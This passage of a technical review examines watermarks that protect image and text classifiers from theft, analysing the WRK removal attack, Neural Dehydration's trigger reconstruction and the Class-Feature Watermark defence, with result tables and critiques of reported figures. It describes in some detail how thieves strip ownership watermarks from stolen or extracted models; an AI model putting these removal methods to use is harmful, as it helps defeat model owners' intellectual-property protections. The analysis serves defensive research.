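| **Victim, ImageNette** | | | | | |
| EWE | 99.95% | 10.55% | 14.29% | 86.42% | 84.35% |
| MEA-Defender | 79.54% | 3.62% | 1.73% | 74.36% | 74.06% |
| Blend | 90.52% | 3.53% | not given | 82.59% | 80.56% |
| Margin-based | 100.00% | 6.00% | 8.00% | 76.01% | 79.39% |

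The margin-based copies are missing because extraction had already removed that watermark. The accuracy of the margin-based victims rose because WRK's fine-tuning uses data augmentation, which the watermark had prevented. WRK also removed the two backdoors that Xiao and colleagues included for comparison. On CIFAR-10, their success rates fell from 97.69% to 0.56% for WaNet and from 94.79% to 6.00% for the composite backdoor.

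On CIFAR-10 victim models, WRK was the only method to bring the success rates of all six watermarks below 10%, which matters to a thief who doesn't know which watermark the model contains. It gave the lowest rate of any method only for EWE and WaNet. FST did slightly better on MEA-Defender and the composite backdoor, and Neural Cleanse did better on Blend. But FST left more than half of the Blend watermark in place, and Neural Cleanse left nearly half of MEA-Defender. WRK had less of an advantage on extracted copies, where FST did about as well on EWE and MEA-Defender and Neural Cleanse did slightly better on Blend. In these three cases, though, WRK's copies were 0.6 to 1.6 points more accurate.

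Xiao and colleagues claim that WRK lowers success rates by at least 88.79% across existing watermarks. If this means percentage points, the claim holds for the CIFAR-10 victims, where the smallest fall is 88.86 points. It does not hold for ImageNette, where the falls are 86.99 points for Blend and 75.92 for MEA-Defender, whose success rate started at 79.54%. If it means a proportion of the starting rate, the claim holds for every watermarked victim on both datasets, and the smallest reduction is about 89%.

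A second claim, that WRK brings every success rate below that of an unmarked model, is wrong for two of the four watermarks. It holds for EWE and the margin-based watermark, but MEA-Defender ends at 7.64% on the CIFAR-10 victim, against 0.96% for unmarked models, and Blend at 9.80%, against 1.53%. An owner could detect these differences, though they are small next to the original success rates of 96% or more. Out of 200 MEA-Defender trigger samples, an unmarked model would give the enforced label to about 2 and the cleaned victim to about 15. An unmarked model would reach 8 or more by chance only about once in a thousand tests.

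That trace might still be useless as evidence. Training on random labels makes a model scatter its predictions on strange inputs, and evenly scattered predictions would match any given label 10% of the time. The three pattern and entangled watermarks all end close to that level on CIFAR-10 victims, between 7% and 10%. An unmarked model might therefore also rise to 7% or more after the same treatment, in which case the trace would be a sign of WRK rather than theft. Putting an unmarked model through WRK would settle this, but Xiao and colleagues report no such control.

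### Which part does the work

Xiao and colleagues ran each step alone. The table shows the remaining success rate on victim models, first for CIFAR-10, then for ImageNette.

| Watermark or backdoor | Boundary perturbation alone | Feature shifting alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 12.30% / 19.21% | 23.55% / 69.14% | 8.75% / 10.55% |
| WaNet | 5.65% / 12.51% | 81.01% / 0.83% | 0.56% / 0.25% |
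| Blend | 45.20% / 87.90% | 57.51% / 6.35% | 9.80% / 3.53% |
| MEA-Defender | 72.15% / 51.03% | 6.78% / 36.84% | 7.64% / 3.62% |
| Composite | 77.20% / 74.99% | 3.80% / 0.59% | 6.00% / 5.96% |

The boundary explanation fits the EWE results well. Perturbation alone removed most of the watermark on both datasets, and on ImageNette, where shifting alone left 69.14%, it accounted for nearly all of the removal. The same is true of WaNet on CIFAR-10. Both designs change the source picture only slightly. WaNet bends it, and EWE can adjust its samples with the fast gradient method, which moves them in the kind of direction that WRK searches.

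Boundary perturbation alone works poorly against MEA-Defender and the composite backdoor, whose triggers combine two pictures. It left between 51% and 77% of these watermarks in place. Feature shifting accounted for most of the removal, and on the composite backdoor it worked better without boundary perturbation. Xiao and colleagues write that adding boundary perturbation to feature shifting substantially improves removal for MEA-Defender, Blend and the composite backdoor. Their results support this for Blend on CIFAR-10 and for MEA-Defender on ImageNette, where neither step was enough alone. The results contradict it for MEA-Defender on CIFAR-10 and for the composite backdoor on both datasets.

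Even for Blend on CIFAR-10, the evidence that boundary perturbation is essential is weaker than it looks. Feature shifting alone left a success rate of 57.51% in Xiao and colleagues' test, but Min and colleagues used the same method on the same type of network and cut a Blend backdoor's success rate from 92.46% to 0.06%. They used 1,000 images, against Xiao and colleagues' 2,500. Their backdoor was in 0.5% of the training data, whereas Xiao and colleagues marked 0.3%, but a variant of Blend at 0.3%, designed to evade such defences, still fell to 1.37%. The settings may explain the gap. Min and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.2 and used a learning rate of 0.01, while WRK uses a weight of about 0.05 and a rate of 0.001. If Xiao and colleagues ran FST with similarly low settings, they underrated it, and better tuning would remove some of WRK's advantage.

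An owner might defeat boundary perturbation by keeping trigger samples far from their sources, but that alone doesn't protect the watermark from WRK. Feature shifting removed most of the watermarks that best withstood boundary perturbation.

### Two scales for one setting

Xiao and colleagues give two sizes for the perturbation that differ by a factor of about fifty. The set-up description gives ε as 1.5 (range 1.0 to 2.0), measured after normalisation, and α as 0.05 (range 0.03 to 0.10). The sensitivity test varies ε from 0.01 to 0.05 and α from 0.05 to 1.5. The main results for EWE and MEA-Defender reappear in that test at ε = 0.03, far below the range in the set-up.

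The most likely explanation is that the sensitivity test swaps the two symbols. If its range of 0.01 to 0.05 is for α and its range of 0.05 to 1.5 is for ε, then both main results use an α of 0.03 and an ε of 1.0 or 1.5, which are within those ranges. Xiao and colleagues also remark that MEA-Defender needs a larger ε than EWE, which is true only after the swap because the printed values of ε are the same for both.

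The table gives the results under the swapped reading, with the success rate for EWE first and MEA-Defender second.

| Weight of the penalty (α) | ε = 0.05 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48.45% / 81.20% | 30.95% / 82.38% | 90.99% / 74.64% |
| 0.03 | 6.50% / 50.92% | 8.75% / 15.20% | 8.31% / 7.64% |
| 0.05 | 2.03% / 24.57% | 0.86% / 16.01% | 4.02% / 8.91% |

At α = 0.03, the size of the perturbation hardly affects the result for EWE. Even a tiny perturbation with random labels leaves only 6.50%, so removing this watermark doesn't require large ones. Size matters a good deal for MEA-Defender, which falls from 50.92% to 7.64% as ε grows. This is consistent with the fact that MEA-Defender's triggers lie much farther from ordinary images than EWE's do.

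If the symbols are right as printed, the attack does not use large perturbations, because a step of 0.03 on pixel values between 0 and 1 is about the size that adversarial training commonly uses. The random labels and the feature shifting would then cause all the effects that Xiao and colleagues attribute to large perturbations.

On either reading, the thief can't measure the success rate and has to choose the settings without it. With the lowest weight and the largest perturbation, the EWE model kept 91.82% accuracy, so the removal would look successful, but 90.99% of the watermark remained. Accuracy does offer some guidance, since at the highest weight EWE models lost between 2.5 and 3.8 points and MEA-Defender models fell to about 80%, with large variation between runs. A thief who strengthened the penalty until accuracy began to drop, then reduced it slightly, would end up near the middle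 row, where the setting in the last column removes both watermarks.

### An earlier version and its figures

The attack in Xiao's thesis has the same name and a similar first step, but otherwise differs. It begins with two tests. If Neural Cleanse finds a trigger in the model, the attack uses Neural Cleanse to remove the watermark. If not, it uses boundary perturbation. The second test measures the least noise that makes the model misclassify domain data. If very little noise is enough, the watermark was probably made with noise, and the attack stops after boundary perturbation. Otherwise, it also fine-tunes the model on domain pictures with random rotations and erased patches. This last step is based on heatmaps showing that a MEA-Defender model attended to the line where the two pictures meet.

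The thesis's results partly support the later ablation. On the CIFAR-10 victim, boundary perturbation alone left 85.02% of the MEA-Defender watermark, fine-tuning on augmented images alone left 13.98%, and the two together left 9.40%. Boundary perturbation alone left 2.62% of the EWE watermark. So in both versions of the attack, the boundary step removes EWE, but removing MEA-Defender takes another step.

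The thesis also gives reason to doubt the published results for extracted copies. The thesis and the conference paper report identical success rates on these copies after WRK: 5.88% for EWE, 4.76% for MEA-Defender and 2.81% for Blend. But the conference version of the attack replaces augmented fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse with feature shifting. Two different procedures would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the published figures were probably carried over from the earlier version. The results for victims do differ, which suggests that Xiao and colleagues reran those experiments. The evidence that the published WRK removes older watermarks from extracted copies, the case for which they designed it, is therefore weaker than the evidence for victims. There are no removal results for copies that carry these watermarks on ImageNette.

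### Rebuilding the trigger samples from the weights

No one outside the team that designed WRK seems to have tested it. Later work on defences treats a different attack as the main threat. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on Neural Dehydration, which Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) designed for thieves who have the model's weights and very little data. Neural Dehydration reconstructs the trigger samples, which WRK avoids doing.

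It does so with the help of batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations and stores their running mean and variance over the training data. Owners show the network their trigger samples unusually often, so those samples leave a mark on the stored statistics. For each class *c*, the thief starts from 250 random images and adjusts them until the model assigns them to *c* and their activations match the stored values. Besides terms that favour smooth, natural-looking pictures, the objective contains the classification loss and

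$$R_{bn}(B) = \sum_{l} \lVert \mu_l(B) - \mu_l \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(B) - \sigma_l^2 \rVert^2$$

Here *μ<sub>l</sub>* and *σ<sub>l</sub>²* are the stored mean and variance at layer *l*, and *μ<sub>l</sub>(B)* and *σ<sub>l</sub>²(B)* are those of the images *B* being constructed. The sum leaves out the last two such layers to give the search more freedom. The thief then fine-tunes the model to give different answers on the reconstructed images, also training on any available domain data.

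Two refinements limit the damage to accuracy. In the first, the thief checks whether the watermark uses a single label by adding noise to the images and the weights and measuring how often the predictions for each class stay the same. If one class is much more stable than the rest, it is probably the watermark's, and the thief unlearns only that class's images. In the second, the thief divides the images of each class into those that resemble ordinary data and those that don't, and unlearns only the latter. For single-label watermarks, the images that resemble ordinary data can even replace real domain data.

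Lu and colleagues tested ten watermarks on CIFAR-10, including EWE, the logo and noise watermarks, and Adi and colleagues' abstract images. They rescale the success rate *x* as

$$S(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1-x}{2(1-\theta)}\right)$$

where θ is a threshold estimated from 20 unmarked models. A score below 50% means that the watermark no longer passes the owner's test, which is not the same as half of the trigger samples still working. If θ were 20%, a score of 47.6% would correspond to a success rate of about 16%.

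With 1,000 labelled images, the attack brought all ten watermarks below 50%, and six of the models lost less than two points of accuracy. EWE fell to 47.6%, while its model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. When Lu and colleagues reconstructed the trigger with Neural Cleanse instead, EWE stayed at 98.4%. With 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images in place of domain data, the attack removed every watermark except the abstract-image one. With no data, it removed all five single-label watermarks, and accuracy fell by at most 5.5 points. Lu and colleagues accept a greater loss of accuracy than Xiao and colleagues, since they count an attack as successful if the model keeps 90% of its accuracy. The abstract-image model, for example, dropped from 93.9% to 86.0%.

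These results weaken one of the arguments for WRK. Xiao and colleagues write that reconstruction largely fails because watermark patterns are so diverse. But they compared WRK only with methods that make no assumptions about architecture, such as the use of batch normalisation. This excluded Neural Dehydration, although the ResNets in their experiments normally contain batch normalisation layers.

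It is unclear how the two attacks would compare on the same model. The refined form of Neural Dehydration became less effective as the owner used more trigger samples. EWE models with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 trigger samples kept scores of 62.3%, 74.9% and 79.6%, all above the threshold. Xiao and colleagues' EWE models used about 2,500. Lu and colleagues point out that a thief with some data could restore the attack's effect by skipping the second refinement, though the model would lose some accuracy.

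Neural Dehydration may also work poorly on extracted copies. The thief trains a copy on the victim's answers to ordinary queries, so the copy's batch normalisation layers store statistics of the thief's own pictures and have never processed a trigger sample. The reconstruction would therefore lack the clue it depends on, even if the copy had inherited an entangled watermark. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on the owners' watermarked models, not on copies. Qiu and colleagues also leave extraction out of their evaluation, arguing that a thief with enough data and computing power to extract a model would more likely train one independently. This difficulty would not affect WRK, which does not use the stored statistics to find the watermark.

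## Watermarks built as a whole extra class

WRK works because owners usually alter an ordinary input and give the altered version a different label. A class-level watermark avoids this. The owner collects many varied samples from outside the model's task, adds no pattern to them, and trains the model to treat them all as one invented class. For a CIFAR-10 model, the samples might be photographs of tulips, wardrobes and lobsters.

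None of these photographs is a marked copy of a domain image, so the model never has to assign different labels to two nearly identical pictures, and training creates no boundary at a short, fixed distance from every car or dog. When a thief perturbs pictures of cars and dogs, the results have no particular reason to fall near a photograph of a lobster.

### An eleventh answer

The first designs of this kind added an output class to the model. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting IP of deep neural networks with watermarking*, still used specially crafted trigger samples, but trained the model to give them a new label. They reasoned that this would not distort the boundaries between the old classes.

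Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class*, also used no visible pattern. They added 100 pictures of apples from CIFAR-100 to the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled them as an eleventh class. The trained network put all 100 apples in that class and scored 89.22% on ordinary test images, compared with 89.07% without the watermark. After thirty passes of fine-tuning on half of the test images, the network still put the apples in the eleventh class. The watermark's success rate stayed above 99% until the thief pruned 60% of the weights.

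Unaltered pictures also helped against a thief who cleans incoming queries. Sun and colleagues passed the trigger samples through an autoencoder before feeding them to the model. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the logo watermark from 100% to 15% and that of the noise watermark from 99% to 16%, because the autoencoder smoothed away the added patterns. The success rate of the apple pictures, which had no added pattern, fell only to 85%.

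An eleventh class cannot cause a false alarm, since an independently trained ten-class model cannot output it, but it is easy to remove. A thief with the weights can delete the eleventh output, and the model will then choose among the other ten as accurately as before. A thief who extracts the model from hard labels will rarely see the eleventh class when querying with domain data, and can build a copy with ten outputs. Sun and colleagues did not test extraction.

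The owner can avoid this by giving the invented class an existing label, as one of the early IBM watermarks did. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier that learns to put pictures of cars into one randomly chosen animal class. Xiao and colleagues propose Class-Feature Watermarks (CFW) in response to WRK. CFW uses the same idea but draws the pictures from several unrelated classes and adds two tuning steps.

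### What happens to the label mismatch

A CFW picture of a wardrobe may be labelled "aeroplane", which is as wrong as labelling a marked dog "ship". Xiao and colleagues argue that the class as a whole is now the artificial part. No real category contains tulips, wardrobes and lobsters, so an unmarked model should spread them over many labels. In their tests, unmarked CIFAR-10 models gave only 12% of the watermark pictures either of the two labels that count towards verification.

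So the mismatch still exists, but in a different place. An unmarked model would give most of the pictures some other label, and training has to override that. If the unmarked model would call a wardrobe "truck", the watermarked network needs a boundary between the wardrobe and nearby truck-like pictures. But the thief cannot find this boundary by starting from a domain image and looking for its altered copy. This helps against WRK, though less than having no mismatch would.

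Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, object to the whole approach. They argue that any watermark that relies on memorised errors leaves a shortcut in the network, which an attacker can exploit to make the model misclassify ordinary inputs. Their evidence includes watermarks with no pattern at all. For ordinary images with random wrong labels, they search for a single perturbation δ whose removal would make the network classify all of those images correctly:

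$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} H\left(y, f(x-\delta)\right)$$

*y* is an image's correct label, and δ is limited in size. Adding δ to new images should then make the network misclassify them. This search cannot be applied directly to CFW, because a wardrobe has no correct CIFAR-10 label to use as *y*. But Zhu and colleagues also describe a second search that needs only ordinary training data, which could show whether CFW makes a model easier to fool. Xiao and colleagues do not report such a test. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing memorised errors with difficult pictures that the model learns to label correctly.

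### Building the watermark

For CIFAR-10, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. Take 150 pictures from ten classes of CIFAR-100 that do not overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes. This is 0.3% of the size of the training set.
2. Check that unmarked models scatter the pictures, if necessary by using a pre-trained model to select them, and that the set is not too far from the domain data.
3. Give all 150 pictures the same CIFAR-10 label and train the network on them together with the domain data.
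4. Fine-tune the network with a loss that entangles the watermark with the main task and keeps the watermark samples close together.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{keep} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{CD^2} - \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{RepS}$$

The first term preserves what the network has already learned. On domain data, it compares the network's outputs with those of a reference model, *F*<sub>1</sub>, presumably the network after joint training. On watermark samples, it compares the network's outputs with the enforced label. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are about 0.5 and 0.0003.

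### Pulling the averages together

The RepS (representation similarity) loss builds on the entanglement measure, the smallest cosine between the average watermark representation and the average domain representation at any layer. RepS adds up the cosines from some intermediate layer *l*<sub>0</sub> to the last layer *L*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RepS} = \sum_{l=l_0}^{L}\frac{\left|h_w^{(l)}\cdot h^{(l)}\right|}{\lVert h_w^{(l)}\rVert\ \lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}$$

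Training raises this sum because it enters the full loss with a minus sign. A sum is a looser target than a minimum, since high cosines at most layers can offset a low one, but it gives every layer a gradient at every step. EWE uses the soft nearest neighbour loss for entanglement, but its temperatures must be tuned along with the network, and Xiao and colleagues found the loss hard to balance against accuracy.

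RepS constrains only average representations. Suppose two watermark samples have the representations (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their average, (1, 0), points in the same direction as a domain average of (3, 0), but the samples are 20 units apart and the next layer may well treat them differently. A varied watermark class is especially prone to this problem because its samples, such as a tulip and a wardrobe, have little in common.

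### Keeping the samples together

CD² stands for "change of distance under distortion". The owner wants the watermark samples to get similar answers from the thief's copy, *F̂*, as well as from the victim. For *N<sub>w</sub>* samples, the ideal loss would be the average difference between the copy's outputs on each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CD^2} = \frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\hat{F}(x_i)-\hat{F}(x_j)\right|$$

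But the copy does not exist yet when the owner trains the victim. Xiao and colleagues therefore approximate it in four steps:

1. They treat the copy as a starting network *F*<sub>0</sub> plus a correction that is linear in the change of weights, Δθ. The output becomes *F̂(x)* ≈ *F*<sub>0</sub>*(x)* + φ(*x*)Δθ, where φ(*x*) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
2. They estimate Δθ as the weight change that best fits the victim's answers to the thief's queries, with a penalty on large changes. The owner does not know the queries, so domain data stand in for them.
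3. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, turns the domain gradients into a matrix *V* of such directions. The estimated Δθ is always a combination of them. A difference between two watermark samples can therefore affect the copy only if it has some component along these directions.
4. They keep only the last layer's weights. The gradient with respect to those is simply the representation *h(x)* that enters the layer.

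The result is a loss that the owner can compute from the victim alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CD^2} = \frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\left(h(x_j)-h(x_i)\right)V\right|$$

Suppose domain representations vary only along the first of two axes, so that *V* contains only the direction (1, 0). Watermark samples at (5, 2) and (1, 2) differ by 4 along that axis, and the loss pulls them together. Samples at (2, 5) and (2, 1) are just as far apart, but the loss does not penalize that distance because, in this theory, extraction will not disturb the second axis.

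The derivation does not fit extraction very well. It linearises the copy around the victim, but a copy that starts as the victim already gives the victim's answers, so training would have nothing to correct. Extraction starts from a random network, which treats the watermark samples differently from the outset, and the derivation drops these differences without explanation. The derivation fits fine-tuning better, because there the thief starts from a marked model and trains it on other labels. Xiao and colleagues, however, present protection against fine-tuning as a bonus.

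The simplified formula also leaves out the singular values, which measure how much each direction matters. If the owner keeps every direction and the domain representations fill the whole space, multiplying by *V* only rotates the differences, so the loss becomes the ordinary distance between watermark samples. This loss can still work, but only by pulling the samples together in every direction.

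Xiao and colleagues compared the main directions of the domain data before and after extraction or removal. In most settings, more than 80% of the cosine similarities exceeded 0.6, with I-BAU as the exception. This supports the idea that the directions are stable, but not that the watermark samples move along them. They got better evidence by varying the strength of the CD² loss. When the final loss was below 0.1, the watermark samples stayed close together in copies, both before and after WRK. At higher values, the samples soon spread out.

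### The second label

If the samples stay together, a removal attack may push the whole group across a boundary at once. Xiao and colleagues saw this in a CIFAR-10 model watermarked with 250 pictures from CIFAR-20, the version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. WRK cut the watermark success rate from 100% to 19.60%, but a t-SNE plot, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions, still showed the representations as a compact cluster.

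An owner who can only send queries to a suspect model does not see its representations. The labels can still give the cluster away. In another test, Xiao and colleagues counted the labels that a model gave to its watermark pictures during WRK, and most of the pictures ended up either under the original label, class 0, or under class 3. They call the new one the deformation label. Label clustering, written WSR<sub>LC</sub>, adds the two shares:

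$$\mathrm{WSR}_{LC} = \mathrm{WSR}(F, D_w \mid y_w) + \mathrm{WSR}(F, D_w \mid y_{deform})$$

The second label is useful as evidence only if the owner can name it before seeing the suspect model's answers. An unmarked network might put a third of the pictures in one class by accident, so an owner who chose the most popular label afterward could make many unmarked models appear stolen.

Xiao and colleagues predict that the deformation label will be the class whose representations point most nearly opposite to those of the watermark label. To find each class's direction, the owner computes the first principal component of the representations of its domain images, the direction along which they vary most. The cosine between the two directions should be negative. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the distortion caused by removal stretches such a pair in opposing ways, so the opposite class takes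 over the watermark's region. After WRK, the deformation labels did have negative cosines with the watermark label, while the directions of the other classes were closer to perpendicular to it.

The rule as printed does not specify the sign of each principal component, and (3, 4) and (−3, −4) describe the same component. Reversing the sign for one class turns an opposite pair into an aligned one, so an owner would have to choose a sign convention and then test the prediction on attacked models before release. The deformation label can also vary between runs or split over several classes, so Xiao and colleagues advise choosing or tuning the watermark label to have only one likely deformation label.

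Counting two labels also doubles the rate expected from guessing, from 10% to 20% for ten classes. Unmarked models mostly scored below the guessing rate, with 12.00% on CIFAR-10, but on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, they scored 15.39%, slightly above the 14.3% expected from guessing.

Older watermarks also fail the looser test. After WRK, label clustering on CIFAR-10 victims was 19.89% for EWE, 19.90% for MEA-Defender and 22.83% for Blend, all close to the rate expected from guessing.

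### Results on five datasets

Xiao and colleagues tested CFW on three image tasks, on DBPedia and on Speech Commands. For CIFAR-20, the watermark came from four ImageNet classes. For DBPedia, a language model wrote 300 texts in the style of the dataset but on subjects outside it. The thief's query pool shared no classes with the watermark. For CIFAR-20, for example, the queries came from the first 100 ImageNet classes and the watermark from classes 530 to 533.

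Every victim had a label clustering rate of 100% before removal. The table gives the other rates, with those for MExMI copies before the slash and those for ActiveThief copies after it.

| Dataset | Unmarked model | Victim after WRK | Copy before WRK | Copy after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.00% | 96.67% | 94.00% / 88.00% | 79.33% / 74.67% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.67% | 96.67% | 85.33% / 81.33% | 70.67% / 64.67% |
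| ImageNette | 11.35% | 95.33% | 86.67% / 83.33% | 76.67% / 73.33% |
| DBPedia | 15.39% | 94.92% | 97.33% / 94.32% | 88.72% / 80.64% |
| Speech Commands | 8.66% | 95.33% | 95.00% / 94.00% | 82.12% / 79.35% |

The abstract and conclusion give 70.15% as the lowest rate for extracted models after WRK. That figure isn't in the table, where the lowest rate is 64.67%, for ActiveThief copies on CIFAR-20. The gap matters little for detection, because 64.67% of 150 watermark pictures is 97, while guessing would put about 15 in the two labels. But 64.67% is the correct lower limit for comparing CFW with another design.

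The abstract also calls its figure a watermark success rate, although the table measures label clustering. The plain success rate, which counts only the original label, is lower:

| Dataset | Victim after WRK | Copy before WRK | Copy after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.72% | 91.20% | 65.60% |
| CIFAR-20 | 94.00% | 82.67% | 56.00% |
| ImageNette | 93.23% | 82.67% | 61.33% |
| DBPedia | 92.15% | 93.12% | 73.45% |
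| Speech Commands | 93.33% | 92.35% | 70.12% |

Even by this stricter measure, CFW does far better than the sample-level watermarks, which WRK brought below 10% on CIFAR-10 copies.

The second label adds less evidence than the higher percentages suggest, because accepting two labels also raises the rate expected from guessing. The KL divergence between the observed rate and the guessing rate accounts for this and measures the average evidence per query. For CIFAR-10 copies after WRK, assuming that the plain rates come from MExMI copies, it is 0.90 for the original label alone (65.60% against 10%) and 0.81 for both labels (79.33% against 20%). On CIFAR-20 the two are nearly equal, at 1.01 and 1.05. Label clustering therefore mainly protects against the case where the whole group moves to the second label and the plain rate collapses.

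The same attack damages the watermark much more in copies than in victims. On CIFAR-10, WRK leaves the plain rate at 94.72% in the victim but lowers it from 91.20% to 65.60% in the copy. This is probably because the victim trained on the watermark pictures themselves, whereas the copy learned the watermark indirectly, from the victim's outputs on other pictures. One of Xiao and colleagues' goals is for the watermark to be as resilient in a copy as in the victim, but CFW does not achieve this.

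Some other attacks weaken the watermark in CFW copies more than WRK does. Xiao and colleagues also tested the eight earlier removal methods and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. All nine left label clustering at 96% or more on victim models. On MExMI copies, label clustering was 72.67% after Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF and 73.33% after NAD and adversarial training, compared with 79.33% after WRK. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger pattern, which this watermark doesn't have, so the retraining that follows the search probably weakened the watermark.

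### Which part of the tuning helps

Xiao and colleagues trained CFW with and without each loss on CIFAR-10 and extracted copies with MExMI. The spread in the last column is the average squared distance of the watermark samples from their centre on a t-SNE plot, in hundreds.

| Tuning | Entanglement | Victim's accuracy | Copy's plain success rate | Copy's label clustering | Copy's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
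| None | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% | 70.00% | 10.30 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% | 77.33% | 11.12 |
| RepS only | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 8.17 |
| CD² only | 0.04 | 93.40% | 68.67% | 84.00% | 2.47 |
| RepS and CD² | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% | 94.00% | 2.74 |

RepS accounts for nearly all of the watermark's transfer to the copy. It outperforms the soft nearest neighbour loss and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points instead of 3.6. RepS alone reaches 94.00% label clustering, and adding CD² doesn't change that figure, although the text credits CD² with raising it from 70% to 94%.

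CD² makes the group far more compact, so its benefit should appear after a removal attack. Xiao and colleagues report that with CD² alone, label clustering persisted even when the plain success rate had fallen below 20%. They plot success rate against accuracy but give no table of the variants after WRK. The spread is a weak measure because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully, and an owner could not compute it without access to the suspect model's representations.

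The untuned version is close to the old IBM design with more varied pictures, but more than half of its watermark survived extraction, while the out-of-domain triggers that Poursiami and colleagues tested fell to chance level. Each of those triggers had its own random label, whereas CFW's pictures are real photographs that share a single label. Because that rule is so simple to learn, a small leak from the victim can determine many of the copy's answers.

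The result for CD² alone is harder to reconcile with the theory. CD² lowered the entanglement score to 0.04, well below the 0.3 at which transfer dropped sharply for the sample-level designs, but the copy's plain success rate rose from 57.33% to 68.67%. A low score is evidently not a reliable sign that a class-level watermark will disappear.

### Other architectures and the thief's filters

A thief rarely knows the victim network's architecture, so Xiao and colleagues tested every combination of ResNet-18, MobileNet and VGG19-BN as victim and copy on CIFAR-10. They report that the choice made little difference to label clustering, before or after WRK. They attribute this to the watermark behaving like an ordinary task, which any capable network can learn. All three are convolutional networks, so the result may not extend to vision transformers, which kept watermarks at quite different rates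 in tests by Ngo and colleagues.

The thief could also try to recognise the owner's queries and answer them wrongly. Since CD² packs the watermark samples tightly together, an unusually dense group of representations might reveal them. Xiao and colleagues ran two standard anomaly detectors, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest, on the last-hidden-layer representations of 1,200 queries. These detectors normally flag isolated points, so the researchers reversed them to flag crowded ones.

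They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermark query looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The highest value was 0.66, so the detectors did better than guessing but would have raised many false alarms. An owner could weaken such a detector further by sending the watermark queries slowly, from several accounts, and mixed with ordinary queries.

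The test covers only detectors that look for density. A thief could instead look for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes, which is why Zhu and colleagues regard out-of-domain triggers as detectable. The autoencoders that Lee and colleagues tried did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 models with unrelated images as triggers. This is encouraging for CFW, but a detector trained for the purpose might do better.

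### How far from the domain the pictures may lie

An unmarked network may put very strange inputs into a single class, which could happen to be the owner's. Xiao and colleagues therefore require the watermark set to lie close to the domain data. They measure the distance *d* between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar samples are within each set with how similar they are across the sets. The owner may claim ownership only if

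$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \ge 0.98$$

A score of 1 means no measurable distance, and 0.98 means that *d* is about 0.14σ. The printed rule does not specify σ, which determines how strict the rule is. With a large enough σ, any collection of pictures would pass. Another owner would have to choose σ by measuring how unmarked models respond to watermark sets at various distances.

The rule also conflicts with the need for scatter, because pictures close to the domain tend to resemble one of its classes. An unmarked CIFAR-10 model might quite consistently call a bus a truck. Using ten source classes reduces this problem, because the model can mostly give a different label to each source class. A watermark made only of apples would lack this protection, which is one reason it needs its own output.

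### The cost in accuracy

On four of the five datasets, the victim model's accuracy fell by at most 0.35 points. On ImageNette it fell 2.7 points, from 88.12% to 85.42%, which the text rounds down to 2%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the images' higher resolution, which makes entanglement with foreign images more disruptive. On the same dataset, EWE lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, Blend by 5.5 and MEA-Defender by nearly 14.

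The size of the ImageNette watermark is unclear because the set-up gives it as both 30 pictures and 1.5% of the training data, which would be about 142 pictures. If the larger number is right, the owner used five times the usual share of foreign pictures, which might explain part of the extra loss.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

All the results for CFW come from its designers. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, and no independent test seems to have followed. More importantly, every attack in the evaluation was designed for other watermarks or for backdoors. WRK looks for boundaries between altered and unaltered domain images, which CFW is designed to avoid. Its failure on CFW victims is therefore weak evidence of how CFW would hold up against a thief who knows how it works.

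Such a thief could first try giving random labels to a large, varied collection of out-of-domain pictures instead of to perturbed domain images, while still training on correctly labelled domain data to protect accuracy. The thief in these experiments already has thousands of ImageNet pictures left over from the extraction. This attack might break up the invented class without the thief ever learning which pictures belong to it. RepS could make the attack reduce accuracy more by tying the watermark to features that the main task needs, but how much accuracy the thief would lose is an open question.

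Neural Dehydration, the reconstruction attack by Lu and colleagues, would be another sensible test for victims. It needs no trigger pattern, removed several watermarks that enforce a single label, and worked better when the owner had used fewer trigger samples. CFW has one label and, on CIFAR-10, only 150 trigger samples.

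## Other ways to make a watermark survive

The argument that extraction erases a watermark depends on the thief's queries lying far from the trigger samples and the victim's answers to those queries being unaffected by the enforced labels. CFW avoids these conditions by using real pictures to teach the victim an invented class. Other recent designs keep a more familiar trigger set but change how the owner makes the triggers, trains the victim or answers queries, and a few use no wrong labels. Some work only against extraction and others only against theft of the weights.

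### Triggers from four classes at once

MEA-Defender builds its triggers from pictures of two classes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, use four, so that the triggers contain more of the features that a thief's ordinary queries teach the copy. The owner makes them as follows:

1. Train an unmarked model and average its representations of each class, which gives every class a centre.
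2. Sort the centres into four groups with K-means clustering and take the class nearest the middle of each group.
3. Shrink one picture from each of these classes to a quarter of its size and tile the four into a single image.
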